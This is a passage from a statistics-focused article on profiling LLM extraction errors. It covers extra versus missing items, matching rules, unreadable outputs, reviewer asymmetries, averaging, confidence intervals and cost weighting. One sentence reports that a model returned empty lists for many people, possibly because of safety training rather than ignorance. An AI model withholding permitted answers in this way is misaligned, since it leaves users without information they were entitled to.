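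In the main results, the models had far more trouble with recall than with precision. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, at 34.9%, with a precision of 64.0%. Part of the low recall comes from the prompt, which says that models may know only five or ten facts about a less popular subject, while the reference has about 110 per subject regardless of popularity. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the suggested numbers, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% at the smallest range to 27.4%, so the wording explains some of the missing facts but probably not most of them.

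One remedy is to count facts that the sources contradict separately from facts that the judge could not confirm. Over all 20 models, the judge found 11.5% of the facts contradicted and 24.2% unconfirmed, so about two-thirds of the apparent extras were not shown to be false. This remedy is better than dividing each model's precision by the reference's 64.1%, which would not correct the scores. GPT-5 Nano, for example, had a precision of 92.8%, probably because it gave only a few facts that were easy to confirm.

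### Near misses

A near miss is an answer that is almost right, such as "glaucoma patients over 40" where the reference has "adults with glaucoma". A strict rule counts it twice, as one extra item and one missing item.

In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, average F1 for linked study details was 20.7 under the strict rule and 71.3 under the lenient one. If the models' lists and the reference each had 100 records, there would be about 79 extra and 79 missing records under the strict rule, and 29 of each under the lenient one. Nearly two-thirds of the apparent errors would be near misses, each counted as both an extra record and a missing one.

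These double counts, like those in the shop's list of products, pull the balance index towards zero without changing the net direction. If a model returned 120 records where the reference has 100, the same F1 scores would give an index of +0.11 under the strict rule and +0.32 under the lenient one.

When a scorer judges precision and recall separately, a near miss can lower one without lowering the other. In the benchmark by Giordano and Razniewski, a model correctly described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and listed its connections, but the judge marked the reference fact that it is a "branch line" as not covered. This added an omission but no extra item. In a small check, people agreed with the judge on 84 of 100 precision decisions and 75 of 100 recall decisions, a difference that could be due to chance.

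The matching rule matters less when the items are exact. In TempoBench, the benchmark in which models must find the smallest set of causes behind an event, some steps have more than one valid answer. Holzer and colleagues rescored 76 sets of results to accept any valid answer. The median change in accuracy was zero, and the largest was 2.6 percentage points. For descriptions, where the choice of rule matters more, researchers should report scores under both rules and count near misses separately.

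### Cut-off and unreadable answers

If a scorer gives zero to an unreadable answer, it can count every reference item as missing and none of the model's items as extra. TempoBench has a particularly strict version of this rule. Its scorer looks for the last complete JSON object in the response and gives the whole response zero if it finds none or if the object omits any step of the record. Records have up to 15 steps, so an answer with 14 correct steps and one missing can score the same as an empty response.

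Holzer and colleagues rescored the models using only the answers the scorer could read, and the models' order did not change. But the direction of a model's errors can still change. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning had a balance index of −0.46 on steps that had a cause, but 22% of its answers were unreadable. If those answers covered a typical share of the causes, recall on the readable ones was about 54 rather than 42, and the index was about −0.25. Nearly half of its apparent tendency to omit causes may therefore come from unreadable answers. DeepSeek R1's index of −0.07 should hardly change, because nearly all its answers were readable.

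In *IatroBench*, excluding GPT-5.2's empty outputs even reversed a result.

Errors in reading an answer can also create extra items. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B three worked examples, the version without instruction tuning often answered the question and then invented further lists and rules in the same format. The researchers cut each output where the invented material began. Otherwise, the scorer could have counted the invented words as extra items. Scoring only the first line of each answer unfairly lowered the tuned model's score in its chat format, because that model sometimes began with an introduction. In another experiment, a tokenisation error in the researchers' code made Llama models' test suites look far worse than they were until the researchers found it.

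An empty list can also be a deliberate answer. Giordano and Razniewski told models to return an empty list if they did not know a subject. GPT-5.4 returned one for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. The researchers suspect that this came from safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. Raising the limit on output length would fix cut-off answers but not these empty lists. Researchers should record why each answer is empty, and calculate the direction of error with and without the unreadable ones.

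### What reviewers notice

Chen and colleagues tested reviewers by planting errors in answer keys. Each of the 240 keys listed the words that share a particular meaning in WordNet. The reviewer saw the correct key, the key with two wrong words added, or the key with two correct words removed, and had to name any words to remove or add.

| Reviewer | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions found | Words removed per correct key | Words added per correct key |
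|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The 7B model caught planted extras about seven times as often as planted omissions, and the 14B model about six times as often. The ratio was 2.3 for the 72B model, but that model also added more than five words to the average correct key, so it may have found more omissions partly by suggesting more words.

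The catch rates for extras also overstate how well the reviewers detect them. The smaller models removed about two words even from a correct key, which had only three to eight, so they will catch some planted extras by chance.

Chen and colleagues corrected for such false alarms by repeating the test with GPT-5.1 and subtracting the share of correct keys on which it made the same kind of edit. They also added a task in which the reviewer saw 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", so it could find every omission by checking the words.

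| Task and planted error | Found | Same kind of edit on a correct key | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, extra word | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 |
| Simple rule, missing word | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 |
| Word meaning, extra word | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 |
| Word meaning, missing word | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 |

Before the correction, GPT-5.1 found extras only about 1.5 times as often as omissions. After the correction, the reviewer clearly detected extras on both tasks, but its result for missing words on the simple rules was too close to zero to rule out chance.

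The correction probably subtracts too much, especially for omissions. To find a planted omission, the reviewer has to name the missing word, but on a correct key any added word counts as a false alarm. A random addition would seldom be the right word, so subtracting the full false-alarm rate removes many genuine finds. The negative figure for word meanings therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.1 did worse than guessing. Some of its "false" additions may also be real synonyms that WordNet lacks. A better measure would be the share of added words that were really missing.

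The evidence supports an asymmetry, but its size depends on the reviewer and the task. All these tests come from one research group and use short lists of words, so the ratio of six or seven may not hold for contracts or medical records.

There is also a logical reason to expect the asymmetry when nobody has a complete list of candidates. Two references can agree on every item in the answer and differ only on items the answer leaves out. A reviewer that checks only the written items can't distinguish between those references, however well it judges each item.

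This is a problem for any study that asks a model to find errors in an output without a reference. If an output has ten extra items and ten missing ones, a reviewer with the 14B model's detection rates would report about nine extras and one or two omissions. The balance index would then be about +0.7, before counting false alarms.

A judge that has the reference can check whether each reference item appears in the output, which makes omissions as easy to identify as extra items. Without a reference, a separate estimate of the expected number of items, such as the experiment count that Price and colleagues used for cold-spraying articles, can at least reveal a shortage. Chen and colleagues did not test whether giving the reviewer the correct count or a checklist would help.

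### Review that only deletes

In some review stages, the reviewer only looks for items to remove. Suppose a draft has six extra items and four missing ones, for a balance index of +0.2. The reviewer deletes five of the extra items and changes nothing else. The final list has one extra item and four missing ones, for an index of −0.6. Anyone who measures only the final list would conclude that the model tends to omit items, although its draft had more extra items than missing ones.

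In Chen and colleagues' formula for this process, each round of review raises precision or leaves it unchanged, and never changes recall. The formula assumes that the reviewer deletes only wrong items. Their reviewers also deleted words from correct keys, so in practice recall would fall.

They report a similar pattern in a school-assessment system, where ten language models wrote 43,227 scored questions. The fill-in-the-blank questions need a key that lists every acceptable answer. A commercial evaluator graded the questions and attributed 316 of 2,586 failures to answers missing from the key and 33 to answers that should not have been there. This gives a balance index of −0.81, and failures from missing answers outnumbered those from extra answers for all ten models.

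The system had already reviewed its own keys over several rounds, which made wrong answers less common and missing ones more common. The ratio of about ten to one therefore reflects both the models and the review, and the first drafts may have been more balanced. The evaluator was also unreliable. When it regraded the same questions, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts on questions with open answers. It may also have suggested missing answers too readily, as GPT-5.1 did. Chen and colleagues treat the ratio as evidence of direction only, and suggest that people recheck 50 to 100 of the failures without seeing the evaluator's labels.

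Another way to repair a list is to generate more candidates and filter them. Chen and colleagues had each model write ten lists, combined the lists, and asked the same model whether each word belonged. The caption for these results refers to the simple word rules, but the scores match the word-meaning task.

| Model | F1, single list | Recall, ten lists combined | Recall after self-check | F1 after self-check |
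|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.169 | 0.425 | 0.188 | 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.229 | 0.548 | 0.491 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.192 | 0.521 | 0.393 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.168 | 0.490 | 0.442 | 0.143 |

F1 fell for three of the four models and rose only slightly for the 14B. Even ten lists combined missed about half of the correct words, and the self-check then removed some of the correct words in those lists. The 3B model rejected more than half of the correct words it had found. The check also left in many wrong words, and precision stayed below 0.17 for every model. WordNet's gaps make the precision figures too low, but they don't explain why the models rejected correct words.

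Repair worked much better with information from outside the model. When Chen and colleagues used the output of a known-correct program to correct test suites, they got 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites as when they discarded those that failed, depending on which model had written them.

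## How to report an error profile

Adding up a study's results can hide the direction of error, even if the study has a good reference and a careful scorer. Suppose models M and N extract products from suppliers' emails in task 1 and from catalogues in task 2, and the reference for each task has 100 products.

| Model | Task | Correct | Extra | Missing | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balance index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
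| M | 1 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.818 | +0.50 |
| M | 2 | 70 | 10 | 30 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.778 | −0.50 |
| M | Both | 160 | 40 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 |
| N | 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 |
| N | 2 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 |
| N | Both | 160 | 40 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 |

M mostly adds items when it reads emails and mostly omits them when it reads catalogues, while N's errors are balanced on both. The models look identical when the two tasks are combined. A shop that saw only the combined totals would not know that M's email lists need items removed and its catalogue lists need items added.

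### Pooling and averaging

Pooling calculates precision and recall from the total counts across all documents, while averaging calculates them for each document and then takes the mean. Long documents dominate pooled scores, so *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* averages over papers to keep those with the most records from determining the result. Both methods are legitimate, but the formulas that link precision and recall to list length hold only for pooled counts.

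Suppose a model reads an email with one product and returns that product plus an extra one. It then reads a catalogue with 100 products and returns 80 of them, with no extras. In total, it has one extra item and 20 missing ones, for a balance index of −0.90. Its precision is 0.5 on the email and 1 on the catalogue, an average of 0.75. Its recall is 1 on the email and 0.8 on the catalogue, an average of 0.9. Putting these averages into the formula for the balance index gives +0.50, which has the wrong sign.

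The averages mislead because precision and recall have different denominators. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) recommends weights that match the units. If each document's precision is weighted by its output length and its recall by its reference length, the averages equal the pooled figures of 0.99 and 0.80. A simpler safeguard is to report the number of extra items minus the number of missing items for each document. The average of these differences, multiplied by the number of documents, always equals the total difference.

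Averaging also produces two versions of F1. The mean of M's two F1 scores is 0.798. If we average precision and recall first and then calculate F1, M gets 0.806. N gets 0.800 both ways, so M scores lower than N by the first method, higher by the second, and the same when we pool the counts. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) proved that the second version is never lower than the first and can be up to 0.5 higher. They recommend averaging the F1 scores, and stating the formula whichever one is used.

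By the same proof, the two versions of average F1 agree only when the ratio of precision to recall is the same in every group. That ratio depends only on how long the model's list is relative to the correct one, so a gap between the versions means that this relative length varies within the data. When GPT-5.4 extracted linked method records from all the scientific papers together, its average precision was 50.1 and its average recall 48.6, which looks balanced. These averages imply an F1 of 49.3, but the published average F1 was 44.7, so GPT-5.4 probably listed too many records for some papers or questions and too few for others. For Gemma 4 on single study details, all three averages were 68.2, so there was no sign of such variation.

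### How certain the direction is

M has 30 extra and 10 missing items on task 1, but this is weaker evidence of over-generation than it looks, because errors in one document tend to occur together. A model that mistakes a delivery charge for a product may do the same with a packing charge two lines later, and a list that stops early loses all its remaining items at once. If the 40 errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the balance index would run from about +0.23 to +0.77. With errors grouped in this way, the interval is probably wider.

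Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on tests with related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average). The standard error became 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each maths question in several languages, and 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. If M's errors clustered as strongly as those on DROP, the margin around its balance index would grow from 0.27 to 0.82, and the direction of its errors would be uncertain.

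One remedy is to resample whole documents. A researcher draws documents at random from the test set, each with all its extra and missing items, and allows repeats until the sample is as large as the original. The researcher calculates the balance index for the sample, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. For reasoning chains, the researcher draws whole problems rather than individual steps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations understate standard errors by 40% to 60%.

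Rerunning a model on the same documents measures a different kind of uncertainty than resampling the documents does. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates variation between a model's answers to the same question from variation due to the choice of questions. Suppose one model always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets 52. Repeated runs would show no variation in either score, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Resampling documents gives an interval for the wider population.

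Repeated runs are still necessary, even when the software always picks the most probable token. The study of scientific papers used that setting, but its repeated runs still differed. The table shows the standard deviation of F1 between runs, in points, when the models read all the papers together:

| Model | Single study details | Final lists about methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.3 |
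| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 | 0.5 |

On linked study details, MiniMax's F1 averaged 40.4 with a deviation of 31.8 points across runs, so a single run would have been nearly useless for estimating its performance.

These deviations are for F1, which can be stable across runs even when the direction of error is not. If M's two rows in the first table were two runs of one task, F1 would differ by only four points, while the balance index would go from +0.50 to −0.50. MiniMax's change to slightly too many method items with separate reading is inferred from a 2.4-point gap between precision and recall. The F1 deviation of 1.3 points does not show whether that gap would appear in another run. Researchers should report the deviations of the extra and missing rates.

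Running each question more times has diminishing returns. In an example by Miller, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the randomness of a model's output just to get steadier scores, since this changes the behaviour under test. Lowering the randomness can also change where the model stops a list.

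Comparing two models on the same inputs removes much of the variation caused by some documents being harder than others. Wang gives figures for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Two such models must differ by about 11 percentage points to be clearly distinct if the analysis treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. To compare directions of error, the researcher can subtract model N's net difference from model M's on each document and analyse the results.

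### Testing the model and the task together

The direction of M's errors changes with the task and N's does not, so neither the model nor the task determines the direction alone. To test whether such a pattern could be chance, we can use the net difference per 100 reference items:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Change between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | +20 | −20 | 40 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the effects of model and task simply added together, changing the task would shift both models' net differences by the same amount. Here the two shifts differ by 40 items, which statisticians call an interaction. Both models average zero over the two tasks, and the tasks average +10 and −10 over the two models. These averages hide the interaction, because from them we would expect a net difference of +10 for both models on task 1, but the real figures are +20 and 0.

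If the errors were independent, the variance of each net difference would be roughly the number of errors in its cell, which is 40 in every case. The four variances add up to 160, so the standard error of the interaction is √160, or about 12.6, and the 95% interval is 40 ± 25, which excludes zero. But if clustering doubled the standard error, the interval would be about 40 ± 50, and the interaction could be due to chance. A better interval comes from resampling documents within each task while keeping both models' outputs for each document together.

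For more than two models, Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, splits each score into an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question and random noise. To test direction, we can replace the score with the net difference for a document, scaled by the length of its reference, and add terms for the task:

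net difference = average + model + task + (model × task) + document + noise

The term in brackets is the interaction. The document term accounts for whatever makes every model produce longer or shorter lists for a given document. Leaving out such a term makes comparisons between models less precise. When Mandujano Reyes initially omitted the term for individual questions, the standard error for comparing two models was 0.0157 instead of 0.0130.

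Another option is to label each error as extra or missing and estimate how the chance that an error is an extra item depends on the model and the task. NIST recommends this family of methods, called generalised linear mixed models, and demonstrates it on right and wrong answers from 22 models.

With many models and tasks, some interactions will look real by chance. Five models and four tasks give 60 two-by-two comparisons like the one above, so about three would pass a 5% test even if no interaction existed. Mandujano Reyes recommends running one overall test first, then making individual comparisons and correcting for how many there are. Among six models on 1,497 shared questions, five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only three still did after correction.

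An interaction does not mean that the direction reverses. If M's net differences were +40 and +10 and N's were both +20, the interaction would be 30, but both models' lists would still be too long on average on both tasks. To claim a reversal for M, a researcher needs an interval entirely above zero on one task and entirely below zero on the other.

### When one error costs more

Let an extra item cost 1 and a missing item cost r. The total cost of a model's errors is then:

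cost = extra + r × missing

If an extra item has weight 1 and a missing item has weight r, M's weighted error total on task 1 is 30 + 10r and N's is 20 + 20r. The totals are equal when r = 1. M has ten more extra items than N and ten fewer missing ones, so its total is lower when r is above 1. On task 2, M's total is 10 + 30r. The two models' totals are again equal when r = 1, but M's is lower when r is below 1.

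| Cost of a missing item (r) | M, task 1 | N, task 1 | M, task 2 | N, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 90 | 140 | 190 | 140 |

Each model's errors cost 40 + 40r over both tasks, so the totals give no reason to choose either model, whatever the value of r. If r = 6, a shop that has separate counts for each task could use M for emails and N for catalogues, which would reduce the total cost from 280 to 230.

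F-beta, the weighted version of F1, seems to offer another way to set these costs. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to scoring image-analysis software, describes β = 1 as equal weighting of the penalties for the two errors. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that F-beta does contain the cost above, with r = β², but divides it by a figure that grows with the length of the output:

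1 − Fβ = (extra + β² × missing) / (output length + β² × reference length)

So β = 2 makes a missing item count four times as much as an extra one, and to make it count twice as much, β has to be about 1.41. The division also favours longer lists. M and N have the same cost on task 1 when r = 1, but M has the higher F1 because it returned 120 items and N returned 100. For the two to tie on F-beta, this has to hold:

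(30 + 10β²) / (120 + 100β²) = (20 + 20β²) / (100 + 100β²)

The right-hand side is always 0.2, so β² = 0.6. So when the cost ratio is between 0.6 and 1, M gets the better F-beta score even though its errors cost more. Ferrer calls this an odd thing to reward and recommends reporting the cost itself.

Ferrer also suggests dividing the cost by that of the best system that ignores its input. For an open-ended list, a natural choice is a system that always returns an empty list, which has no extra items but misses every correct one. A model beats the empty list only if r is greater than its number of extra items divided by its number of correct ones. In Qian's study of cyberattack reports, GLM-5.3-Flash returned about 14 extra vulnerability identifiers for each correct one, so it beats the empty list only if a missing identifier counts more than about 14 times as much as an extra one. Allowing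 for the gaps in that study's reference would lower this figure somewhat.

The right weight for an omission relative to a spurious detail depends on the use. Roberts and colleagues list four uses of language models with patients' records: suggesting diagnoses, summarising the history of a problem, answering questions and drafting notes. Both errors can do harm in all four. For instance, a spurious detail can support a wrong diagnosis, and a missed laboratory result can leave an answer based on an older one. Their case for worrying more about omissions supports a relative weight above 1 for these tools, though they concede that doctors often don't check statements against the linked sources. They know of no large study of the harm from omissions, so they can't give a specific number.

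One way to estimate the ratio of expected harm between missing and extra items is to multiply the harm each does when uncaught by the chance that nobody catches it. The 14-billion-parameter reviewer that Chen and colleagues tested overlooked planted omissions about six times as often as planted extras. If both errors did equal harm when uncaught, a missing item would do about six times as much expected harm as an extra one, ignoring false alarms.

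In computer security, the ratio can be below 1. Organisations share lists of indicators, such as files and network addresses connected with an attack, and block whatever is on them. According to *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a harmless value on such a list causes false detections in every organisation that blocks it, while a missing indicator means one lost opportunity for detection. The three language models in its test had a precision of 0.51 to 0.78, so 22% to 49% of the values they reported were wrong. Because readers weigh extra and missing items so differently, a study should publish its counts and let them apply their own ratio.

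### A sample profile

The profile below uses the counts for M and N, and the remaining entries are invented. Each task has 20 documents with five products each.

| | M, task 1 | M, task 2 | N, task 1 | N, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra items (share of output) | 30 (25%) | 10 (12.5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| Missing items (share of reference) | 10 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| Substitutions, included in both rows above | 6 | 5 | 12 | 14 |
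| Length ratio | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Balance index | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% interval | +0.12 to +0.80 | −0.81 to −0.10 | −0.40 to +0.38 | −0.37 to +0.41 |
| Empty or unreadable outputs | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

M's two unusable outputs on task 2 account for ten of its 30 missing items. Without them, its balance index is −0.33, so it still omits more than it adds. Alongside the table, a study should state:

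- the unit, such as a product with its price
- the matching rule, and how much a stricter or looser one changes the counts
- how complete the reference is, and who checked the extra items against the source
- the cause of each empty or unreadable output
- the full prompt, including any worked examples and the output mode
- the reasoning setting and the limit on output length
- how many runs there were, and what the researchers resampled to get the interval

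An error profile should include the output mode because it can change the number of usable answers. Ferguson and colleagues got 107 valid outputs out of 210 when they put the schema in the prompt, but only 77 when they used the providers' own modes for enforcing it. Some of those modes rejected the larger schemas.

Published studies tend to give part of such a profile:

| Study | Gives | Leaves out |
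|---|---|---|
| *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* | Unit, three matching rules, precision and recall by task, empty outputs, variation in F1 | Pooled counts, confidence intervals |
| Chen and colleagues | Completeness of each reference, reasoning setting, intervals | Precision and recall for the main word lists |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Matching rule for each field, causes of all 103 invalid outputs | Separate omission and hallucination rates in the main results |
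| *HyperLogic* | Shares of wrong answers with missed and added cases, a separate category for miscounting, prompts | Number of cases missed or added in each answer |
| Panda and colleagues | Shares of outputs with too few and too many steps, share with a readable final answer | Number of steps missing or added in each output |

A study that reports two of these figures may still not show how many outputs are counted in both. In the arithmetic procedures that Panda and colleagues tested, the share of outputs with too few steps rose by 12.9 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures for a 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while the share with a readable final answer fell by 12.5 points. These may be largely the same outputs, in which case much of the apparent skipping could be answers that broke off. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the share with too few steps rose by 53.8 points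 and the share with a readable final answer fell by only 4.4, so unreadable answers can explain only a small part of the increase. A count of outputs with both problems would show the overlap for each model.
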